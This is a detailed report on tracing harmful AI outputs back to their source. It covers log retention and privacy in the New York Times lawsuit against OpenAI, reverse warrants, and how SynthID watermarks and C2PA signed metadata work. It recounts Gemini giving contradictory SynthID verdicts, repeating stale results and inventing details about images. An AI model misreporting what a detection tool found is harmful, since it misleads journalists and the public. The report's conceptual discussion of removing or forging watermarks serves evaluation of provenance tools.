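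A miss is also weaker evidence when the artifact is code than when it is an essay. A coding agent may write a program through hundreds of small edits, so the finished file may never appear in a single output. Malware also often reaches investigators in compiled form. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions and usually discards the comments and many of the names. Investigators would have to reconstruct something like the source before searching, and the reconstruction may share little wording with what the model wrote.

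## The New York Times case: what keeping every output costs in privacy

A developer can search only the outputs it has kept, and once it keeps them, other people can ask to read them. This happened in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright lawsuit that began in December 2023. The newspaper and several other publishers want to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles, so their lawyers sought the same records that an investigator would search for a harmful artifact.

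### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May the company had not told her whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May she directed OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

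According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of its programming interface (API). ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or outputs.

In June, OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users decide whether it keeps their conversations. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference that a user deleted a chat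 to hide wrongdoing is stronger for someone who has just generated a ransom note. But people also delete chats about an illness or a failing marriage, and an order to keep everything preserves those chats too.

The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed in October, allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, many of them obscure news sites. That last term resembles a targeted investigation, since it doesn't prevent the deletion of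 other users' data.

In late October, OpenAI said it still held user data from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but OpenAI probably still had it in October.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, which number in the tens of billions according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). They asked for 120 million and accepted, as a first step, a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. The company said in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the sampled conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe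 copyright, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

OpenAI offered to search for the conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Stein found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

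Identifying details were hard to remove properly. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its conduct in the case. They say in their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation, in the data they received in December 2025, and that Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers say it still hid many of their own names and web addresses. A search by words relies heavily on names, so heavy redaction can hide a harmful artifact along with the person who generated it.

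Light redaction, by contrast, can leave people identifiable. A critic of Wang's order argues in TagTeam's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* that with a little work people can link much of almost any "anonymized" dataset back to individuals. Deleting a woman's name from a chat does little to protect her if she also says that she is the only vet in a small town and is getting divorced.

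The sample would be nearly useless for attribution even with every word intact. A random sample can show how often ChatGPT repeats news articles, but an investigator needs to find one particular output. If OpenAI holds 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million has a 0.1% chance of including that output.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), she told the two sides to agree on a way to de-identify the logs. On 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI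 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Stored does not mean searchable

The July motion also raises the question of whether any developer that reports finding no match had the means to find one. In May 2025, Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content and would have to design one at considerable cost.

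The News Plaintiffs say this was false. According to them, Monaco admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could search its logs, and the company had already looked for the plaintiffs' articles in large sets of de-identified conversations. They also say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copied text attached to the newspaper's complaint. That comes close to an artifact-first search, because the company started with specific outputs and looked for their source.

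OpenAI denies obstructing the publishers and accuses them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The two accounts may be partly compatible. The publishers themselves say OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Searching 78 million prepared conversations takes much less work than decompressing tens of billions. Krishna and colleagues also assumed that the index already existed when they made their estimate for a laptop search.

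An investigator should therefore ask a developer which records it searched as well as what it found, and should ask quickly. The publishers say that routine deletion removed more than a million conversations, about 5% of those chosen for the 20 million sample, before OpenAI delivered it. An investigator can reduce such losses by immediately asking the developer to preserve records from the likely period and leaving arguments about access until later.

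### How long the companies keep conversations

Without a court order, retention depends on the product and the user's choices. The figures for OpenAI come from its statement about the lawsuit. Those for Claude's and Gemini's consumer apps come from the terms in force in 2025, which may have changed since.

| Service | Usual retention |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
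| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrator decides; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| OpenAI API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | None |
| Claude consumer apps | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training on it |
| Anthropic API | None by default, but 30 days for the most capable models |
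| Gemini consumer app | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

These periods have exceptions. Anthropic keeps flagged material for two years, and OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons.

Under zero data retention, a developer keeps no outputs to search. If a fifth of a model's outputs go to customers with this arrangement, the developer's log can cover at most 80% of the total. Those customers may keep their own records, but one committing fraud has good reason not to. Yet a hospital or law firm may be unable to use the service if the developer stores patients' or clients' confidential information.

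### A warrant that started from a prompt

Police have begun to use ChatGPT text to identify people. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, October 2025) describes a case from Maine. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the US Department of Homeland Security, had been trying to identify the administrator of a child abuse site on the dark web. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared prompts and replies. These seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes, as Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* notes, but they could still lead investigators to the account.

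The government asked OpenAI for the names, addresses, payment data and other conversations associated with that account. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers the request properly narrow. It covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies, which makes a false match very unlikely. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. Its contents are not public, so outsiders can't tell how the company found the account or how many other people's records it had to search.

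Investigators usually seek a warrant for a suspect, but with a "reverse" warrant they start with a place, a search term or a prompt and ask a company who matches it. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who googled a certain street address, which may identify an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. She reports that Google received so many demands for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history.

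An artifact-first search exposes people who aren't suspects, and it does so in two stages. The developer first compares the artifact with everyone's conversations, including those of people with no connection to a crime. Some people may not mind this, because a computer does the comparing. The developer then hands over the accounts that match, which does more harm. In the earlier example, a search of one day's ChatGPT replies gave about 25 false matches. If it also found the real source, all but one of the matching accounts would belong to the wrong people.

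Some of the wrong people may be closely connected to the artifact, such as a victim who pasted in a threatening letter or a journalist who wanted it translated. If the warrant covers whole accounts, as the one in Maine did, the police also receive everything else these people told the chatbot.

OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025) guards against broad requests by requiring enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A request that quotes a long reply verbatim would probably meet that test, while one for "anyone who asked about pipe bombs" should fail it. But this is the company's own policy, and a judge could order OpenAI to go beyond it.

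### What each side wants from the logs

Privacy advocates argue that the only reliable protection is not to have the data. Pfefferkorn thinks a company that stores readable information about its users will eventually get a government request for it, and then more requests. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. In a later lecture, Pfefferkorn (2026) added that remembering more makes a chatbot more useful but also makes its log a more complete record of the user's life. She also worries about what governments will look for, since a warrant could start from prompts about a protest or an abortion as easily as from a ransom note.

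Investigators can point to the Maine case, where agents had struggled for a year to identify the suspect before they got a lead from the prompts. They can also argue that short retention helps offenders, who know when they committed the crime and can wait for the log to expire. Victims have an interest in the search, and so does an innocent person whose account could show that they did not generate the text. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), expects many more such warrants.

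Investigators have the strongest case for keeping outputs when they hold a long, distinctive text and need to find the account that produced it. Their case for keeping every conversation for years is much weaker, because most artifacts that matter probably surface sooner and a huge store of old conversations produces more false matches. Privacy advocates are right that a promise of limited use doesn't bind a court, as the Times case shows. But a developer that keeps no outputs also can't correct a false accusation against its model or its user.

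### Hashes and embeddings in place of text

A developer could store a cryptographic hash of each output. The hash can't be directly turned back into the text, but it matches only an exact copy. To recognize edited copies, the developer could instead hash every run of eight consecutive words. A 100-word letter has 93 such runs, and replacing one word in the middle changes only eight of them.

If someone changes a share r of the words at random, the share of runs that survives is about (1 − r)^8:

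| Words changed | Eight-word runs that survive |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 6% |

Storing only hashes of the outputs would work well for copied or lightly edited text, but badly for a thorough paraphrase. The developer also couldn't read the stored conversation. It could confirm that its model had returned much of the letter, but not whether the user had supplied the letter in the prompt, unless it had hashed the prompts too.

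The hashes still leak information, because anyone who has them can test whether somebody generated a particular sentence. Hashing overlapping runs of words is worse because it lets an attacker rebuild the text. Suppose the attacker guesses that a letter begins "I am writing to complain about the". The attacker can add each word in the dictionary in turn and hash the resulting eight words until a hash matches one in the store, then drop the first word and repeat the process to find the next one. Mixing a secret key into the hashes stops a thief who doesn't have the key, but not the developer or anyone who can compel it to help.

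Embeddings work better for matching paraphrased text, but they protect privacy less well than they seem to. Researchers have reconstructed short texts from embeddings with high accuracy. Even without reconstruction, a search for texts close in meaning to "I have just been diagnosed with HIV" would identify many of the users who had said so. Embeddings also give a court little to inspect, since two letters can have similar embeddings without sharing a sentence.

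### Short retention with longer holds

Another option is to keep the full text of every output for perhaps 30 days, and anything a safety classifier flags for longer. The loss in coverage depends on how late artifacts surface and how many the classifier flags. Suppose 60% of inquiries arrive within 30 days and the classifier has flagged half of the remaining artifacts. Coverage is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. A polite email that tricks an accountant into paying a false invoice looks harmless, so the classifier might flag only 5% of such artifacts, which would reduce coverage to 62%.

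Keeping flagged material longer can matter a good deal, since eight months passed between the flag and the attack in the Tumbler Ridge case. But the flagged store, though smaller than the full one, is more sensitive. It is likely to contain novelists' murder scenes and messages from people who were thinking about suicide, and a thief or a prosecutor would find them already sorted. A court can also override a short retention period, as the May 2025 order did when it replaced OpenAI's 30-day deletion with open-ended storage.

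A developer could combine the two designs by replacing unflagged text with keyed hashes after 30 days. It could still recognise a verbatim copy of the invoice email a year later, but it could no longer read the conversation around it. This seems better than keeping everything or nothing, at least for text.

### A sealed team

A developer can also keep the full text and limit who may search it, as OpenAI says it does with the data from 2025. This doesn't reduce the developer's ability to attribute an artifact. A small team can run the search, read the prompts and discard accidental matches before anyone outside sees them. The team can also reveal results in stages, giving the police the matching passage first and the account only after a judge has seen how distinctive the match is.

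The text remains exposed to court orders, break-ins and dishonest insiders. Outsiders also have to trust the team, and the dispute over what OpenAI could search shows that this trust can fail badly. Letting an outside expert into the sealed system might help, but a similar arrangement in the Times case led to complaints. OpenAI made its training data available for inspection in a controlled setting in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI engineers later erased programs and search results from one of the machines. A court-appointed expert with a separate copy of the search results would be in a stronger position.

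### Cryptographic matching

Private set intersection is a way for two parties to find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. The investigator turns the artifact x into a number H(x) by hashing it, and the developer does the same with each stored output y. Each side also chooses a secret number, a for the investigator and b for the developer. They then proceed as follows:

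1. The investigator sends H(x)^a, and the developer returns it raised to the power b, which gives H(x)^(ab).
2. The developer sends H(y)^b for every record, and the investigator raises each to the power a, which gives H(y)^(ab).
3. The investigator looks for H(x)^(ab) in the developer's list. A match means that x and y are the same text, apart from a negligible chance of error.

The arithmetic uses a number system where nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers. The developer doesn't learn what the police are looking for, which helps if the artifact is secret evidence. The police learn nothing readable about the other records. At 32 bytes each, a list of 10 billion entries would take up 320 gigabytes, which is manageable.

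This basic version finds only exact copies. Matching eight-word runs would also find lightly edited copies, but would multiply the size of the list by roughly the number of words in an average reply. Comparing embeddings is possible in principle but needs far more computation. The developer also never sees the artifact, so it can't check whether it is a famous speech or a standard form.

The answer can be sensitive. An investigator who may submit unlimited texts could check whether anyone had generated a certain leaflet for a demonstration, then try another, without the developer knowing. A court would have to approve each text and limit the number of queries. The method also doesn't reduce what the developer stores, because the developer needs either the outputs or their hashes to compute the list, and a court can order it to preserve either.

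## The altered White House photograph: reading Google's watermark

A developer that watermarks its pictures can recognise them later without storing every output. Google has marked its AI images since 2023 with a system called SynthID. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to check a picture for the mark by uploading it to Google's chatbot, Gemini (Android Authority, 2025). Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the number of marked items at more than 20 billion.

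The check can work well. In July 2026, many people shared a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID mark in it. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* notes that the mark had survived screenshots, which normally lose the original file's metadata. Six months earlier, however, Gemini gave three incompatible answers about a photograph the White House had published.

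### How the mark gets in and how Google reads it

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes the system's two neural networks. The encoder very slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture. The decoder gives any picture a score, which is high if the picture appears to contain the encoder's changes.

The two networks learn together. The encoder marks a picture, a program crops, compresses or otherwise alters the marked and unmarked versions, and the decoder has to tell them apart. Training looks for the pair of networks with the lowest average value of

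ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random alteration. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder gives the wrong answer, and d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original. The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. A looser limit would make the mark easier to find after heavy editing, but people would start to notice it. The DeepMind team tested new versions by looking at marked and unmarked pictures side by side, aiming for a mark so faint that they could do little better than guess which picture had it.

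Google then compares the decoder's score with a threshold, which involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as a search of stored outputs. Gowal and colleagues favour setting the threshold by comparison with pictures whose status they know. With n unmarked pictures for comparison, they calculate

ρ₀ = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high as the suspect one) / (n + 1)

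If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score as high as the suspect picture, ρ₀ is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A developer that accepts one false alarm in a thousand would call the suspect picture marked. A second calculation counts how many marked pictures score as low as the suspect one. If the score is plausible for both kinds of picture, the system can abstain, which gives the developer the "undetermined" answer that OpenAI's checking service lacks.

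The smallest possible ρ₀ is 1/(n + 1), so a developer that wants to promise no more than one false alarm in a million needs at least 999,999 unmarked pictures for comparison. These also need to resemble the pictures people will upload, because a threshold based on holiday photos may be wrong for scanned newspapers.

The encoder works on finished pictures, so it can mark the output of any model, including another company's. OpenAI has adopted SynthID, according to EBU Spotlight. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that a fake photograph of Britain's home secretary was traced to OpenAI's tools through its SynthID mark in September 2026. A SynthID mark alone therefore no longer shows that a picture came from Google.

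The mark can also carry a message, called the "payload", which can be used to distinguish one source from another. Gowal and colleagues write that the payload helps them serve different models, users and deployment settings, but they do not specify what Google's own marks record. This matters for privacy because, if the payload identified an account, Google could trace any picture generated with its tools and posted anonymously.

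### What Google has published about errors

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They altered the photographs in 30 ways and set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. Among the other watermarks they tested in the same way, Meta's WAM did best overall. The last column below shows the average number of wrong bits in SynthID-O's 136-bit payload, calculated from their accuracy figures.

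| Changes to the picture | SynthID-O marks found | WAM marks found | Wrong bits in SynthID-O's payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except resizing | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 0.6 |
| All kinds, most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% | 2.6 |
| Several at once, most severe | 98.06% | 55.96% | 14 |

Suppose that the detector in Google's products did as well as SynthID-O did with random changes, and that every Google picture carried the watermark. If the chance that Google's model made an artifact was 5% before the test, finding the watermark would raise it to about 98%. Finding no watermark would lower it to about 1 in 95,000, so Google could rule out its own models with some confidence.

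The watermark's coverage may be close to complete, since Gowal and colleagues state that Google watermarks all its AI-generated imagery. But they also mention the option of leaving out difficult cases, such as pictures that are almost all one colour.

The detector itself is the bigger uncertainty. The paper gives neither the error rates nor the threshold for the version in Google's own products. A false positive rate of 0.1% would be too high for some purposes. Gowal and colleagues expect websites to run such detectors on most of the content people share, and at that rate a billion unmarked pictures would produce a million false alarms.

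The test also used pictures that the encoder had marked as a whole. Gowal and colleagues leave to future work the problem of detecting "fractional" marks, where only part of the content comes from AI. The White House picture was a real scene with an altered face, so the published figures may be of little use in judging it.

Reading the payload is harder than finding the mark. After severe combined changes, the decoder still finds 98% of the marks but gets about 14 of the 136 bits wrong. A developer can add repetition to correct such errors, but the message must then be shorter. Without that correction, a few wrong bits could point to the wrong model or customer.

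### Three answers about one photograph

In January 2026 US federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, an activist. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene on X, but with her in tears. Her lawyer, who was there, said she had not been crying. The White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored, and a spokesperson responded to questions with "The memes will continue." It remained unclear whether someone had used Google's AI to alter the photograph.

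According to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), its reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version to Gemini on 22 January and asked whether SynthID detected Google's AI. Gemini replied that, based on SynthID, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two. It said Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story attributing the alteration to Google's AI.

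A few hours after publication, a Google spokesperson said the company could not replicate the result and asked for the files. The reporters sent them, but when the spokesperson asked whether they could get the same answer again, they could not. Gemini's second answer described the White House picture as "an authentic photograph" and Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. It did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. Gemini's third answer, less than an hour later, cited SynthID and stated that the picture was not made with Google AI, though another company's tool might have been involved.

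Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first prompt, which the reporters had not saved. They described the prompt and suggested that Google look up their queries in its logs. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager at Google, said "none of us here have been able to" replicate the first result. Google never explained the discrepancy.

The second answer is worthless as evidence about the watermark. A missing watermark can't show that a photograph is authentic, and the answer describes a stoic face, which doesn't match the picture the reporters were asking about.

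The first answer looks more credible because Gemini flagged both copies of the altered picture and cleared the original, but Gemini could have done this without the watermark. It had all three pictures to compare, and the difference between them was obvious. Google explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to compose a reply. Gemini may have compared the faces, worked out which pictures were altered, and wrongly presented that conclusion as a SynthID result.

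The first and third answers contradict each other. A decoder should normally give the same file the same score, so a change within hours suggests a problem in how Gemini called the detector or reported its result. Google may instead have updated the detector in between, or its software may have resized the uploads differently. If the picture carried a faint or partial mark, its score could have been close enough to the threshold for a small difference in processing to change the answer.

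Google's failure to replicate the first result is some evidence that the picture had no Google mark. The evidence is weaker because Google did not say whether its staff ran the detector directly or asked Gemini again. The Intercept concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the later ones had missed a real mark. The origin of the alteration is therefore unknown, at least to the public. Google was in a much better position to find out because it had the files, controlled the decoder, and might still have had logs of what the detector returned for the first query.

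Even if the third answer correctly reported that the detector had found nothing, "not made with Google AI" was too strong a conclusion. Google's guidance encourages this mistake. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a Gemini help page, says that if the tool finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. Further down, it also says that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations.

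### A chatbot between the user and the detector

*Warning*, Schenk's July 2026 article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, showed that Gemini could report the wrong result even when the detector was probably working. Schenk had noticed that Gemini first found a watermark in a video, then reported in later chats that there was none.

To investigate, Schenk prepared two pairs of files. Gemini generated a picture of a confused-looking robot and animated it into a short video. Schenk also took a real photograph of a confused-looking fact-checker and recorded a real clip. He then opened four separate chats and asked in each whether the first file had a SynthID watermark, before uploading a second file and repeating the question:

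| First file | Second file | Gemini's answer about the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI picture | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI picture | Real photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

In every chat, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file. Each time, a graphic indicated that Gemini was contacting a verification tool, so users had good reason to think the result was new. Other staff reproduced the problem with different files. It occurred even when the first file was a picture and the second a video.

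An error like this is dangerous because repeating the check doesn't expose it. A journalist who checked ten pictures in one chat would have got the same verdict on all ten, and asking again about the tenth would have seemed to confirm the mistake. Schenk advised users to start a new chat for each file. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm that it worked.

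There is little evidence that the same bug caused the answers about the White House picture. Nobody has shown that the bug existed in January. It also doesn't obviously explain the first answer, in which Gemini gave different verdicts on files that the reporters had uploaded together. The bug fits the second answer better, because a description of a stoic Levy Armstrong would suit Noem's photograph. But The Intercept does not say whether the reporters asked again in the same chat, and Gemini did not claim to be reporting a SynthID result.

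Gemini can also add false details that the detector did not supply. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tested a picture of President Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot. Google's AI had made the whole picture. Gemini told Novak that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men, so anyone who trusted that answer would have believed that the meeting took place.

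A standalone detector avoids some of these problems because no chatbot interprets the result. For a long time, Google offered one only to selected journalists and other testers. According to Novak, Google opened a public website, SynthID.com, on 7 October 2026, which checks for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao.

### Real photographs with positive results

Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported evidence of a different kind of fault. Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Full Fact says Google has since updated the detector, which now returns "Unsure" for these images.

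We can't calculate a false positive rate from the five images without knowing how many genuine pictures the detector cleared. It is also hard to be certain that the five were genuine. A politician may not know that an assistant used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from the background, and Full Fact calls the images only "apparently real". Google's change doesn't settle this, because "Unsure" could mean either a false alarm or a small AI edit.

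Still, "Unsure" is the better answer when the evidence is this weak, because a false "made or edited" label could lead voters to think that a politician had faked a photograph. But answering "Unsure" more often means that some pictures with real watermarks will also get that answer, so a developer will be able to confirm fewer of its own.

In February 2026 the photographer Georg Berg had already complained to Google that SynthID's detector flagged authentic photographs after professional editing. He warned that careful photojournalism would look more suspicious than quick snapshots (Berg, 2026). This is one person's account, and confirming it would require independent tests on the original files. But it is plausible that the detector responds differently to heavily processed photographs than to the pictures Google used to set its threshold.

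When Google's tool appears to be wrong about a picture, an investigator should consider three explanations:

| Explanation | What has happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misread the picture | It found a mark that isn't there, or missed one that is | Run the detector on the camera's original file and on each later version |
| The chatbot misreported the result | The detector was right, but Gemini's reply was wrong | Use a new chat, then compare with the standalone detector |
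| Someone lightly edited a real photograph with AI | The mark is real, but the scene is too | Compare the picture with the original and ask what software the photographer used |

A correct detection can still mislead people if the edit was light. Google says a positive result means that its AI created or edited "all or part" of a picture. That covers both an invented riot and a photo of a real protest from which the photographer used the AI to remove a litter bin. For videos, Gemini also indicates which parts contain a mark.

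The opposite error, missing an edit made with Google's AI, is also possible. Google lists "Likely too small an edit" among the reasons for an unclear result, because a minor alteration may not carry a detectable mark. A small edit can still do a lot of harm, as when adding tears to one face changes most of the picture's meaning.

The investigator should also save the original file, the exact prompt, the time and the full reply. The Intercept had kept its files and screenshots of Gemini's replies, but without the prompt Google could not repeat the first test exactly. The investigator should upload one picture at a time. Google recommends cropping a screenshot tightly around the picture and avoiding collages.

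### Removed and forged marks

All these faults can occur when nobody is trying to cheat. Gowal and colleagues also consider attackers, who may want to remove a mark to pass off an AI picture as real, or forge one to attribute a picture to the wrong source. They consider perfect security impossible. Google aims to make attacks as difficult and expensive as possible, especially for people who can't see inside the encoder or decoder.

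A developer's denial is weaker if attackers can remove the watermark. If they had removed it from half of the harmful pictures that Google's models made, failing to find it would lower a 5% starting chance that the picture came from those models only to about 2.6%, compared with the 1 in 95,000 calculated earlier. Attackers can also accept some loss of quality, because a slightly blurred deepfake may be just as convincing on a phone. Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID to withstand ordinary editing and tested it against weak versions of an attack in which another AI model redraws the picture. How well it withstands strong versions remains an open question.

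A positive watermark result is weaker evidence if people can forge Google's mark. Suppose forgers put it on 1 in 200 of the artifacts that come from elsewhere. Together with the 0.1% rate of accidental false alarms, this would reduce the chance that a positive result is correct from 98% to about 90%. A forged mark can also discredit a real photograph. For example, someone photographed taking a bribe would benefit if the mark made the photograph look AI-generated.

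Google makes forgery harder by tying each mark to the content of its picture, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. It can also limit how often people use the detector, since attackers may learn from its answers. Google says Gemini allows about ten image checks in 24 hours, which is enough for most journalists but not for an attacker who needs thousands of attempts. Outsiders need the detector to check a company's claims, but each query they are allowed may also help an attacker.

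Some weaknesses are hard to fix later because Google can update its decoder but can't change the marks in billions of pictures that people have already downloaded. Google has to keep recognising old versions of the mark, and Gowal and colleagues note that newer versions may inherit the old ones' vulnerabilities.

Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring two matches as a stronger defence against forgery. The picture would have to contain the right payload and also resemble an entry in a database of embeddings that Google computed when it generated its pictures. A forger who put Google's mark on a real photograph would pass the first test but should fail the second. The database would bring back some of the privacy risks of keeping logs, and they expect that a developer would have to delete entries after a certain time. Once an entry was deleted, the developer could check only the watermark.

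## OpenAI's verification service: signed metadata and public checks

OpenAI also puts Google's SynthID watermark in its images, but it adds a signed record that can include the company, the model and the time. In May 2026 it previewed a web page where anyone can upload an image and check for both signals. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the launch and an expansion on 31 July, when the company added audio and a programming interface (API) so newsrooms and platforms could build the check into their own software. The upload page now also accepts PDFs, though it doesn't list video.

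The service looks only for OpenAI's own signals, so a positive result is a good deal more specific than "an AI made this".

### How Content Credentials work

The signed record follows C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and three others founded the coalition in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Camera makers and news organisations also use the standard to document real photographs.

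The public name for these records is Content Credentials. When ChatGPT generates a picture, OpenAI's software creates the record in four steps:

1. It writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and that the tool used AI.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and puts it in the manifest, which ties the manifest to that one file.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only OpenAI should have.
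4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to OpenAI.

In symbols, with H for the hash function:

h = H(picture)

signature = Sign(private key, manifest containing h)

Anyone who receives the file can recompute H(picture), compare it with h, and check the signature with the public key. Finally, they can follow the chain of trust from OpenAI's certificate to the authority that issued it and on to a list of authorities that C2PA recognises.

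Each check detects a different kind of tampering. If someone repaints a face in an image, the image no longer matches the hash in the manifest. If they put the new hash into the manifest, the existing signature becomes invalid, and they can't make a new one without OpenAI's key. If they sign with their own key, no recognised authority will confirm that it belongs to OpenAI.

With a 256-bit hash, the chance that an unrelated picture matches the manifest is 1 in 2^256, or roughly 1 in 10^77, so an accidental match is practically impossible. By contrast, OpenAI gives no false positive rate for the watermark in its announcement or API guide.

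### One response, field by field

OpenAI's API guide prints a sample response for an image:

| Field | Sample value | What an investigator can say |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA outcome | detected | The file carries a record in which OpenAI declares it AI-generated |
| Validation state | trusted | The record is intact, and a recognised authority confirms who signed it |
| Issuer | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | The signer was OpenAI and not another company |
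| Model | gpt-image | The record attributes the picture to an OpenAI image model |
| Generation time | 27 July 2026, 18:34:12 UTC | Any copy from before this time needs another explanation |
| SynthID outcome | not_detected | Nothing on its own |
| SynthID model and time | null | Nothing, since a watermark result may lack these details |

The values are evidently placeholders, because the response gives the date of the check as 5 May 2026, almost twelve weeks before the picture was made. In a real case, dates in that order would mean that a clock or record was wrong.

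The sample also combines a trusted manifest with a missing watermark, which would be odd in practice. If the hash still matches, nobody has edited the picture since OpenAI signed it, so later editing can't have damaged the watermark. The sample date also rules out a picture made before May 2026, when OpenAI announced watermarking for images. So either the product didn't add a watermark or the detector missed it, and an investigator would have to ask OpenAI which.

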